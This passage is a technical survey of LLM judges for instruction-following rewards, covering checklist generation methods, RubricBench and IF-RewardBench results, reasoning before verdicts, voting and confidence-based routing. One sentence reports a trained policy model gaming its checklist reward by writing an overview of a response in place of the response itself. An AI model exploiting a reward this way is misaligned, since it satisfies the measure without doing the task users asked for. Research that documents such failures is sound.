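Judges in *IF-RewardBench* also did worse when constraints formed a sequence or depended on a condition. To check "if the lamp is in stock, give the price", a judge must first establish whether the lamp is in stock. If it gets that wrong, its verdicts on every constraint that depends on the condition may also be wrong.

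The stability of verdicts also varies by constraint type. In *MCJudgeBench*, the commercial judges changed their verdicts most often on whether a response was faithful to a source text and, for some models, also on whether it was factually correct or plausible. These checks depend on interpretation, unlike a count, which has one right answer. Wen and colleagues suggest that a yes or no may be too crude for style and situation constraints. A response can sound like Churchill in one paragraph but not in the next, and an instruction to imitate him doesn't specify how much is enough.

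## Writing the checklist automatically

People wrote or checked nearly all the checklists in those tests. That isn't practical for a training run with 100,000 instructions, so developers have language models write the lists. Model-written lists improve some judges' verdicts, but human-written lists improve them far more. The gap appears narrower when an instruction states its constraints explicitly, although the evidence comes from little more than a hundred pairs.

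### Three ways to generate a checklist

In direct prompting, the simplest method, a language model receives the instruction and writes yes/no questions from it. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt, which requires the questions to cover everything clearly relevant, avoid vague wording and reuse the instruction's own phrases. The ban on "affordable" becomes a question almost word for word. The model gets less help with requirements the shop left unstated, such as that the notice should describe the lamp.

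A second method starts from responses that fail. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, treat a requirement as anything whose absence would make a response fail. They generate a list in three steps:

1. Four small Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, respond to the instruction. Their responses vary in quality.
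2. Qwen 2.5 72B reads the responses and writes yes/no questions covering the ways a response could fail.
3. It also gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.

If one small model writes four sentences about the lamp and another writes a chatty advertisement, the list will probably cover sentence count and tone. The researchers made lists for 130,000 real user requests this way and added one fixed question to each, asking whether the response addresses the request directly and suits its context. Without that question, a policy model sometimes learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

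The third method compares a good response with a bad one. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4.1 mini an instruction with a preferred and a rejected response. The model first extracts the instruction's stated requirements, called hard rules. A requested formal tone would count as one, even though a program can't check it. The model then lists specific reasons why the preferred response is better and rewrites each as a principle that could apply to any response.

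If Response B is preferred to Response A, the hard rules would include the ban on the forbidden word. Comparing the two responses might also produce the principle "uses plain, factual sentences", which describes B but isn't something the shop requested.

A judge model then compares the two responses using the new checklist, and the researchers keep the checklist only if the judge picks the labelled winner. This removes many bad checklists, but a useless one still passes about half the time by chance. Finally, they fine-tune Qwen3 8B on the remaining checklists so that it can write one from the instruction alone.

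Comparing two responses shows only how they differ. If both notices state the price, the comparison gives no reason to put the price on the list. The *OpenRubrics* prompt avoids missing stated constraints by extracting them first, and the prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) also treats content that both responses share as probably essential. *CDRRM* (2026) instead requires as few rules as possible, each of which must separate the two responses. Such a list suits the pair it came from, but it could miss faults in later responses.

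Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, therefore went back to writing checklists from the instruction alone. Before writing any criteria, their model reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would expect, and how a response could fail while looking relevant.

### A good and a bad checklist

A good checklist for the lamp instruction has five questions. Four are the ones from the previous section, on the sentence count, the price, the forbidden word and the tone. The fifth is about the task itself, namely whether the notice describes the lamp.

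Response A scores 4/5 and Response B scores 5/5. Here is a bad list that looks just as reasonable at first glance:

| Question | Problem | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the notice clear and engaging? | Vague, and the shop didn't ask for it | Yes | No |
| Does it have three sentences and state the price? | Two constraints in one question | Yes | Yes |
| Does it suggest where to use the lamp? | Invented | Yes | No |
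| Does it present the lamp as good value? | Invented, and encourages the forbidden word | Yes | No |
| Is its tone formal? | None | Yes | Yes |

A now scores 5/5 and B scores 2/5. Every verdict in the table is defensible, so a better judge would not correct the ranking. The ranking is wrong because the checklist has no question about the forbidden word and includes invented questions on which the more elaborate notice scores higher.

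### Do sample responses improve the list?

Viswanathan and colleagues compared direct prompting with their failure-based method on InFoBench, a set of 500 instructions that each contain several constraints. They rated the checklists for 50 of the easier instructions by hand, and GPT-4o rated the checklists for all 500.

| Quality (%) | From failures, by hand | Direct, by hand | From failures, GPT-4o | Direct, GPT-4o |
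|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
| Comprehensive | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| One requirement per question | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Objective | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Follows from the instruction | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |

Both sets of ratings favour the failure-based lists overall. The human raters preferred them for 28 instructions against 19, which could be chance, but GPT-4o preferred them by 256 to 203, which probably isn't. The two sets differ on which lists are more comprehensive, the quality that sample responses ought to improve most. GPT-4o also found almost no compound questions in the directly prompted lists, while the human raters found many, so its ratings may be unreliable for that fault.

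The researchers then used each kind of list to label preference pairs and trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on those pairs with DPO. The FollowBench column gives the share of responses that met every constraint.

| Checklists used in training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Direct | 75.8 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| From failures | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

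(The IFEval figures are averages of four scores. The paper prints 76.9 for direct lists, but its four scores average 75.8.)

The failure-based lists did better on two benchmarks and made no difference on the third. The researchers warn that IFEval scores varied between their trained models, so small differences there are likely to be noise. A small later test in *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) found no advantage. GPT-5 mini wrote both kinds of list for 100 pairs of responses from RewardBench, and GPT-5 applied them. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs with direct lists and in 70 with lists based on sample responses.

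The contrastive method is harder to assess from *OpenRubrics* itself. Qwen3 8B averaged 57.7% over ten sets of test pairs when it wrote lists and judged with no special training. The average rose to 70.1% after Liu and colleagues trained one copy to write lists and another to judge. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better lists rather than better judging.

Another of their comparisons tests the effect of having a checklist at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% without a checklist and 71.3% with checklists written by GPT-4.1 mini. Its score rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on the constraint items in RewardBench 2, but fell from 89.6% to 79.6% on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs.

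In one *OpenRubrics* example, the user asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two 7-billion-parameter judges without checklists chose a response that exceeded the limit, and one of them assessed both responses as within it. The judge using the *OpenRubrics* checklist, which included the limit as a hard rule, chose correctly.

### RubricBench: model-written and human-written lists

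Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, measured how far model-written checklists fall short of human ones. They collected 1,147 preference pairs from existing datasets, including *RewardBench 2* and HelpSteer3. Each pair had to meet at least one of three conditions:

- The instruction combines several stated or implied requirements.
- The rejected response has a misleading surface: it is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, better formatted, or more confident in tone.
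- Judge models' written evaluations of the pair contain at least two reasoning errors.

Two annotators separately wrote a checklist for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final lists have four to six questions. The judges then compared each pair with no checklist, with one written by the same model, and with the human one. These are the 2026 accuracies, as percentages:

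| Judge | No checklist | Model-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own checklists, but the Gemini models gained only two or three. Every judge gained at least another 22 points from the human checklists.

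#### Scores below chance

DeepSeek's score of 38.8% with no checklist is below the 50% expected from guessing because of how the researchers chose the pairs. Suppose a judge gets 800 of 1,000 ordinary pairs right, and most of its 200 mistakes come from preferring the longer or more polished response. If a filter for misleading pairs keeps 150 of the pairs the judge got wrong and only 100 of those it got right, the judge scores 100/250, or 40%, on the remaining pairs, despite being 80% accurate on ordinary ones.

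The same selection probably increases the benefit of checklists. A judge with a poor checklist, or none, already gets most ordinary pairs right, so a human-written one could not add 27 points on those pairs.

The score without a checklist also depends heavily on the prompt. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran GPT-4o mini on the same pairs and got 56.1% with no checklist, 16 points more than Zhang and colleagues got. In their test, the score fell to 51.8% when the model used its own checklists. The advantage of human checklists is more robust. With them, gpt-oss-120b scored 84.7% in one team's test and 83.1% in the other's.

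#### What the model-written lists lack

Zhang and colleagues compared the questions in model-written checklists with those in human-written ones. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human questions. The best method, CheckEval, starts from general criteria written by people. A prompt modelled on *OpenRubrics* produced 15 questions per instruction and recovered 47.5% of the human questions, but 73% of the questions it produced matched nothing on the human list.

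Two questions matched only if essentially the same responses would pass both, so "Is the notice short?" would not match "Does it have exactly three sentences?" Some of the unmatched questions were therefore reasonable ones that the annotators had left out or worded more narrowly. The matching was done by a model whose judgments agreed with people's on 79% of a sample of 200, so all these percentages are approximate.

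Poor checklists make people less accurate too. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators chose the labelled winner 92% of the time with checklists written by people, but only 61% of the time with checklists written by Gemini. As a judge, Gemini scored 83% with the human-written checklists and 54% with the Gemini-written ones.

Extra computation didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 sampled lists instead of four, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57% regardless of the number of lists. Having the model revise its list also made little difference. Repeated sampling can average out random errors, but when a model leaves a requirement out of one list, it will often leave it out of the others too.

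More questions did help when humans wrote them. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two randomly chosen human questions, already higher than with a full model-written list, and 85.3% with eight.

### Stated and implied constraints

Many of the requirements that the models missed aren't stated in the instruction. In one pair, the user asks what 120,000 in savings will come to over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human-written list requires the response to ask for the rate. The model-written list checks the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed 3%. On the safety pairs, the human-written lists often required a refusal, which the harmful request didn't mention. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% on these pairs with its own lists and 91.3% with the human-written ones.

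Stated constraints should be easier to list, because the model only has to find them. The instruction-following pairs in *RubricBench* partly support this. Zhang and colleagues used the *OpenRubrics*-style prompt for DeepSeek and Gemini. That prompt gives the model only the instruction, so these results don't test the trained *OpenRubrics* generator. Sun and colleagues used their own prompt for gpt-oss-120b.

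| Judge | Model-written (%) | Human-written (%) | Gap | Gap on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 8.1 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 85.5 | 11.3 | 27.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.4 | 85.5 | 16.1 | 24.1 |

The instruction-following pairs make up 8.8% of the benchmark, which would be 101 pairs, but the published percentages fit about 124. With 124 pairs, DeepSeek's gap is 10 pairs (8 points) and Gemini's is 14 (11 points). Each gap has a standard error of about five or six points, which is too imprecise to tell whether the true gap is 5 points or 20. On the other pairs, both judges have a gap of about 29 points, which is larger by more than three standard errors. The narrower gap on instruction-following pairs is therefore unlikely to be chance, at least for DeepSeek and Gemini.

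The reason for the narrower gap is less clear. On these pairs, Gemini did much better with its own lists than it did on the whole benchmark (74.2% against 58.0%) and equally well with human lists, which fits the idea that stated constraints are easier to list. DeepSeek did only five points better with its own lists, but 14 points worse with human ones. Its gap is narrow mainly because the human lists helped it less, perhaps because it applied them incorrectly.

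The category is also an imperfect proxy for stated constraints, since the human lists for these pairs can include implied requirements. A direct test, which Zhang and colleagues don't report, would label each human question as checking a stated or an implied requirement and count how many of each kind the models recovered.

Furuhashi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's checklists with human-written ones on 50 InFoBench instructions, whose constraints are mostly explicit. More than half of the questions had an equivalent on the other list, a higher rate than most methods achieved on *RubricBench*, though the matching was probably looser. But the questions that only people wrote were often about output format, which is usually the most explicit kind of constraint, so models evidently miss some stated constraints too.

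### Evidence that checklists often don't help

Furuhashi and colleagues asked whether a judge needs a checklist for every response. They tested GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters as judges, all from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o wrote all the checklists, using six prompts that varied the length and level of detail or had the model revise its first attempt.

Each judge first evaluated every item ten times without a checklist. The researchers used the checklist only where the verdicts disagreed by more than a set amount. If a judge preferred the plain lamp notice in all ten runs, the researchers kept that verdict. If its verdicts split seven to three, it judged the pair again with the checklist.

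In the pairwise task, one of two kinds tested, judges compared pairs of responses from LLMBar and some older datasets. Selective use of a checklist brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and prompt, where about two would be expected by chance. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B improved with all six prompts, while four of the other judges improved with none.

In the other task, judges rated 250 InFoBench responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured agreement with expert ratings. None of the 48 combinations improved this agreement significantly. No prompt for writing checklists was consistently best on either task.

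These results are weaker evidence against checklists than the paper's title suggests. On the pairwise task, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. The null result on ratings may be partly due to disagreement among the experts, which limits how closely any judge can match their scores, with or without a checklist. Their scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones.

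The researchers also removed questions one at a time to see which ones lowered agreement with people. Most had little effect. They read the 204 questions that lowered agreement most and considered 87% of them reasonable. Most of those overlapped with questions that people had written. So a reasonable question can lower agreement with an overall rating if the experts gave little weight to the requirement it checks.

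### Learning which questions matter

Sun and colleagues agree that model-written checklists are unreliable. Five judges averaged 57.4% accuracy on *RubricBench* without a checklist and 57.3% with checklists they wrote themselves. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained eight points, while Qwen3.5 397B lost six. They attribute this to models describing a good response in general terms, such as "clear and complete", that fit both of two similar candidates.

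Their method, Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), builds one shared bank of about 1,000 criteria and learns which to use for each instruction. A language model proposes criteria by contrasting the preferred and rejected responses in about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3. For a new instruction, a small network picks six criteria from the bank. A judge compares the two responses on each criterion $i$ and gives a value $z_i$, and the total is

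$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i w_i z_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance and $\alpha_i$ is its relevance to this instruction. The value $z_i$ is 1 if only the first response passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if they get the same verdict, with 0.25 added if the judge prefers the first response on that criterion or subtracted if it prefers the second. The first response wins if $F$ is positive. The main part of the training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with $F$ in place of the reward gap, so SVR works much like a scalar reward model whose inputs are readable criteria.

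An invented example with three criteria compares the plain lamp notice (B) with the polished one (A):

| Criterion | Combined weight $\alpha_i w_i$ | $z_i$ for B against A |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys restrictions on wording | 0.5 | +1.25 |
| Includes the requested facts | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| Uses engaging language | 0.2 | −1.25 |

The total is 0.625 − 0.075 − 0.25 = 0.30, so B wins. If each criterion had a weight of 1, the total would be −0.25 and A would win.

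Training lasts three rounds. After the first two, SVR collects the pairs it misranked or ranked correctly by only a small margin, and a language model writes a plausible but inferior alternative to each preferred response. Contrasting these close cases produces new criteria, and the program drops criteria that are redundant or hardly used. (The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples nearest to it.)

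With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on *RubricBench* in 2026, compared with 59.0% for the judge's own lists and 83.1% for human lists. On the instruction-following pairs, SVR and the human lists both scored 85.5%. The same bank averaged 80.6% across the five judges without retraining.

Much of this gain comes from the learned weights. When Sun and colleagues gave the six chosen criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only five points above the accuracy with the judge's own lists. Accuracy fell less, to 73.5%, when they instead replaced the contrastive prompt with one that asked what makes a good response. The contrastive prompt therefore seems to produce more useful criteria, but learning their weights improved accuracy more.

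HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of *RubricBench*. The researchers removed training examples that shared long runs of words with the test sets, but SVR could still have learned preferences typical of HelpSteer3's annotators. The people who wrote the human lists had no such training data. The results on the constraint items in *RewardBench 2* offer some reassurance, since the same judge scored 81.9% with SVR, 67.5% with no list and 70.2% with a list it wrote itself.

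SVR did not reproduce the human checklists. The two approaches disagreed on 27% of the *RubricBench* pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. In one pair, the user asked for a polished version of a personal introduction, and SVR chose a set of suggestions over the rewritten text because it had no criterion for whether the response did the task. A shared bank also can't include a constraint as specific as the ban on "affordable", only a general criterion about restrictions on wording, which a model may then adapt to the instruction.

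Optimising checklists for correct rankings can make them less faithful to the task. Liu and Wang trained their checklist-writing model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a checklist led a fixed judge to score the preferred response higher. The judge became more accurate on preference pairs, but the checklists matched expert-written ones less closely.

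## Whether reasoning before the verdict improves accuracy

Having a judge write out its reasoning before its verdict usually makes the verdict more accurate, though the size of the gain varies a lot. Like a checklist, this is a way to make the judge look at each constraint.

A judge may write a rationale or long reasoning before its verdict. A rationale is a short explanation that the prompt asks for, such as "Response A contains the word 'affordable', so it fails." Long reasoning, often hundreds of words or more, comes from models trained to work through problems before they answer. These models also tend to be newer and better in other ways, so most of the comparisons below are between the same model with its thinking mode on and off. The rest are between two models with the same base.

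### A short rationale

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan and colleagues had two judges check constraints with and without a rationale. The 2026 scores are balanced accuracy on a mix of easy and hard items.

| Judge | Method | Verdict only (%) | Rationale first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Separate calls | 69.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Separate calls | 75.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | One pass | 61.0 | 69.9 |
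| GPT-4.1 | One pass | 63.4 | 70.4 |

Writing a rationale before the verdict raised accuracy by 8.4 points for Qwen and 6.7 for GPT-4.1 when the judge checked each constraint in a separate call. The gain was about the same when the judge checked all the constraints in one call, so a rationale doesn't offset the accuracy lost by combining them. GPT-4.1 gained most on single requests with several constraints (from 70.0% to 82.9%) and only two or three points on instructions with conditions or sequences.

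These gains are probably somewhat overstated. GPT-4.1 helped to label the items, which inflates its score. Qwen was not used for labelling and gained more, so the effect is real. But the labels came from judges that explained their verdicts, which could favour any verdict reached with an explanation.

Results on the same benchmark show roughly how much long reasoning adds to a rationale. QwQ-32B and Qwen 2.5 32B share a base model, but QwQ was trained to reason at length. Both wrote a rationale in the main test. On the easy items, QwQ scored 80.4% and Qwen 76.6%. Most of that difference came from single requests with several constraints, where QwQ led by over nine points, compared with about one point on conversations and system prompts. The models' training also differed in other ways, so reasoning may not account for all of the gap.

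### Long reasoning about constraints

Wen and colleagues ran a cleaner test on *IF-RewardBench* by switching off the thinking mode of two judges. The checklist prompt still asked the judges to explain each verdict, so the test compares long reasoning with a short rationale. The scores are Kendall correlations from 2026.

| Judge | Task | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | Checklist | 0.284 | 0.422 |
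| GLM-4.6 | Overall judgement | 0.253 | 0.270 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Checklist | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Overall judgement | 0.106 | 0.129 |

Thinking raised the share of pairs that GLM-4.6 ordered correctly from roughly 64% to 71% when the model had a checklist, but made almost no difference when it didn't. A plausible reason is that the checklist gives the model specific qualities to assess, whereas a judge without one can reason about the wrong qualities. Qwen-3-32B doesn't fit this explanation. It gained a little from thinking on both tasks, and the checklist helped it about as much with thinking off as on. Two models that behave so differently are too few to establish a pattern.

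Reasoning also can't correct a false premise. In one benchmark case, the system prompt requires a single sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single quotation marks. GLM-4.6 identified the conflict in its reasoning but chose the wrong response on the grounds that the user's latest instruction should take priority. Its correlation on such conflicts was −0.568, the worst of the 16 judges listed. These conflicts are too rare in the benchmark to explain why thinking improved its overall judgements so little.

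In early 2026, Lee and colleagues tested four commercial judges on *MCJudgeBench*, with and without reasoning before the verdict. The last column shows the share of constraints on which five runs of the same prompt did not all give the same verdict.

| Judge | Reasoning | Macro-F1 | Accuracy (%) | Runs disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 0.592 | 77.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 0.616 | 80.9 | 14.7 |
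| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 0.607 | 82.1 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 0.637 | 82.8 | 5.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 0.585 | 82.2 | 2.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 0.603 | 84.8 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 0.518 | 85.5 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 0.569 | 83.6 | 14.8 |

Macro-F1 rose for all four models with reasoning on. Each gain is small for a test with only 98 constraints not fully met, but all four would rise by chance only one time in 16. Flash-Lite's plain accuracy fell, however. With reasoning off, it scored about the same as a program that always answers "yes", so it was probably marking nearly every constraint as met. Reasoning seems to have made it stricter, so it caught more of the rare violations but wrongly failed some constraints that the response had met. For ranking responses, the benefit outweighs the harm, because missed violations do the most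 damage.

Reasoning before the verdict can make a judge less consistent across repeated runs, which accuracy doesn't measure. Haiku's verdicts varied on 2.9% of constraints without reasoning and on 14.1% with it. The model writes different reasoning on each run, and a borderline verdict can depend on which considerations come up. Sonnet became slightly more consistent with reasoning, so this isn't inevitable. A developer who uses a judge like Haiku as a reward can expect the same response to sometimes earn different scores on different runs.

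### Gains and costs on general judging

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing them every pair of responses in both orders. The compute column gives the computation used with thinking as a multiple of that used without it, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Thinking | Chat (%) | Hard chat (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Compute |
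|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 1 |
| 0.6B | On | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 2.2 |
| 1.7B | Off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 1 |
| 1.7B | On | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 1.8 |
| 4B | Off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| 4B | On | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Thinking added about ten points on average at every size. The largest and most consistent gains were on the reasoning task, which consists of maths and code. The hard-chat results matter most for instruction-following, because most of the hard-chat pairs come from LLMBar, where a polished response departs from the instruction. Thinking added 19 points there for the 4B model but only two for the smallest, which stayed below chance. Reasoning apparently improves a model's judgement only if the model already has some ability to judge.

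Thinking barely improved accuracy on safety. Written rubrics that explained what counts as a proper refusal and when refusing is a mistake worked much better for the two larger models, raising the 4B model to 95.3% and the 1.7B model to 84.5%. A judge that lacks the policy can't infer it by thinking longer, just as GLM-4.6 couldn't infer that system prompts take priority.

Thinking also made the 4B model less sensitive to presentation. When the two responses swapped places, it kept its verdict 91% of the time, compared with 83% without thinking. When another model padded the worse response with extra words, consistency was 83% with thinking and 74% without. In Lee and colleagues' tests, reasoning made GPT-5.2 less consistent when an identical prompt was repeated but slightly more consistent when the prompt was rearranged. Rearranging changed 8.6% of its verdicts with reasoning and 9.0% without.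 Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became less consistent on both repeated and rearranged prompts.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made similar comparisons in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, testing Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Again, thinking helped most with maths and code. It did little for safety and factual knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the individual cases they read, thinking helped when the judge had to verify something step by step and was redundant when the better response was obvious. It did harm when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations.

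Wu and colleagues measured that harm. They ran their 8-billion-parameter reward model on 14,632 comparisons from RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, both with and without reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning corrected 1,803 wrong verdicts but overturned 860 right ones. The balance was closer on JudgeBench, where it corrected 180 and overturned 127. Some of these changes are probably chance, since a model's verdict on a close pair may vary between attempts.

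Estimates of how much more computation reasoning takes differ widely because the papers measure different things. Jayarao and colleagues count all the arithmetic, including reading the prompt and both responses, and found that reasoning takes about twice as much. Zhang and colleagues count tokens, and found that reasoning took 3.4 times as many on safety pairs and 11.2 times as many on general ones. The difference in waiting time is larger still, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds for a quick verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one.

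### Why reward models trained to reason still misjudge constraints

Given these results, the low scores of RRM and RM-R1 on *IF-RewardBench* are puzzling. Both models reason at length before every verdict, yet their correlations averaged only 0.072 and 0.052. They did best on single requests, with correlations of 0.144 and 0.114, but QwQ-32B, a general model that also reasons at length, scored 0.280 on the same task.

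The age of the underlying models may partly explain the low scores, since prompted models of the same Qwen 2.5 generation also scored close to zero. But QwQ-32B, which has the same base as RRM and RM-R1, averaged 0.178, so a model with an old base can score well above 0.05.

The pairwise format may also be part of the explanation, because comparing two responses directly draws attention to style. It can't be the whole explanation either, since QwQ and all the other prompted judges also compared pairs. Wen and colleagues tested the reward models only on overall judgements, so we don't know whether RRM or RM-R1 would do better at checking one response against a checklist.

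The training data best explains this. Both models learned from general preference pairs, where a judge can often pick the winner without checking any constraint. *IF-CRITIC* learned from verdicts on single constraints and did far better, although it also had a checklist. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) report similar evidence in *Multi-Crit* for judges of answers about images. Training on overall preferences improved the judges' verdicts on visual grounding, but the improvement did not carry over to separate criteria. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at noticing when a response wins on one criterion and loses on another.

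The prompt may also have contributed. Wen and colleagues' judging prompt puts instruction-following first, while RRM was trained with a prompt that lists it among several general criteria.

None of these explanations has been tested directly. One test would be to run the general model from which RRM and RM-R1 started, a Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, as a prompted judge on the same benchmark. A score of about 0.18, like QwQ's, would mean that the later training on preference pairs made the model worse at judging constraints, while a score of about 0.05 would mean that the training merely failed to help.

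### Reasoning compared with voting

A developer can also use extra compute to get several quick verdicts and take the majority, but on general judging this improves accuracy much less than reasoning does. Jayarao and colleagues combined three quick verdicts from each model, which took three times the compute of one. This raised the 4B model's average over the four tasks by 0.9 points, while reasoning raised it by 10.5 points and used less compute than the three verdicts.

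The reason is that the model keeps making the same mistakes. It got 77.1% of the reasoning pairs right with one quick verdict. If its errors were random and equally likely on every pair, a majority of three would be right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.87$$

The actual result was 77.8%. Most of the errors must therefore recur each time the model judges the pair, and voting can't remove those.

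Voting looks better for overall judgements on *IF-RewardBench*, where Wen and colleagues applied it to judges that were already thinking. Five votes raised Qwen-3-32B from 0.129 to 0.165, and seven raised GLM-4.6 from 0.270 to 0.304. Both gains are larger than the gain from thinking on that task. With a checklist, thinking helped both models more than voting did. But a vote among five reasoned verdicts takes about five times as much compute as one, and nobody has compared a single reasoned verdict on constraints with a set of quick verdicts that uses the same compute. Lee and colleagues did not try voting, but it should suit judges like Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reasoned verdicts vary from run to run, because it averages out random variation.

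A vote among different models has the same weakness if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Pan and colleagues tested majority voting on human-labelled constraints that their four base judges disagreed about. The majority was right 69.5% of the time, while o3, a reasoning model, was right 79.9% on its own.

### Reasoning only when a quick verdict is doubtful

If reasoning changes only a minority of verdicts, a judge could save most of the compute used for reasoning by doing it only on the pairs that need it, but those pairs are hard to identify.

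#### Confidence in the first verdict

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, use the probabilities that the judge gives to its two possible answers. The model, built on Qwen3 14B, reads a pair and outputs "A" or "B" immediately. A program then calculates

$$c = \left| \log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} \right|$$

If $c$ is at least 5, the initial verdict stands. Otherwise the model writes a short reflection and then gives a final verdict, which may differ from the initial one. The threshold is strict, since it requires odds of about 148 to 1, or 99.3% confidence. If the model gave the plain lamp notice a probability of 0.9, $c$ would be only 2.2, and the model would have to write a reflection.

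A model that has given an initial verdict may just repeat it. To discourage this, the researchers put each training pair in the data twice, once with "A" as a forced initial verdict and once with "B", and rewarded only the final verdict. One of the two initial verdicts is always wrong, so the model has to learn when to change its verdict. A version trained without this step averaged 82.7% when it always reflected, almost the same as CAMEL's 82.9%, although the researchers call the step crucial.

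The gain from reflection depended on how the model was trained. Reflection added 6.1 points for CAMEL, but only 1.9 points for Qwen3 14B without further training and 0.4 points after fine-tuning on verdicts alone.

The Fast-Slow reward model of Wu and colleagues works in a similar way but requires two signs of doubt before it reasons. The first is a small gap between the probabilities of the two answers. The second is a low value of

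$$C_T = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P(x_j)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the 20 most likely tokens other than "A" and "B". A low value means that noticeable probability has leaked to tokens that aren't verdicts at all. The thresholds are the average values on training pairs that the model judged correctly. When both measures fall below them, a program adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which the model has learned to treat as a cue for written reasoning. The two modes share the same weights and the same prompt, so the model doesn't have to read the responses again.

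The table gives the average accuracy of both designs on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench in 2026.

| Reward model | Always quick (%) | Reasons when unsure (%) | Always reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL 14B | 76.8 | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| Fast-Slow 8B | 77.6 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Fast-Slow 4B | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.5 |

CAMEL kept about 70% of the gain from reflection. Zhu and colleagues plot its accuracy against the number of tokens it writes, and at a threshold of 5 it beat two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 with far fewer tokens. (One of those versions writes about 900 tokens per pair on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench.)

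The Fast-Slow model was no less accurate on average than when it always reasoned, but it saved only a modest amount of text and time. The 8B version wrote 22.5% fewer tokens, and the average time per pair fell from 26 seconds to 19. It saved 39% of the tokens on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where most pairs are hard. If the model had always picked the better of its quick and reasoned verdicts, it would have scored 90.3% on JudgeBench instead of 73.0%. It probably couldn't reach that score in practice, because some verdicts in either mode are lucky guesses.

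#### A router trained to a budget

The third design is RACER, from Zhang and colleagues. Before the judge produces any output, a small neural network uses an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a text) of the instruction and both responses to choose whether to turn thinking on. RACER therefore works without the judge's token probabilities, which are often unavailable for commercial models, but its training requires pairs that the judge has evaluated both with and without thinking.

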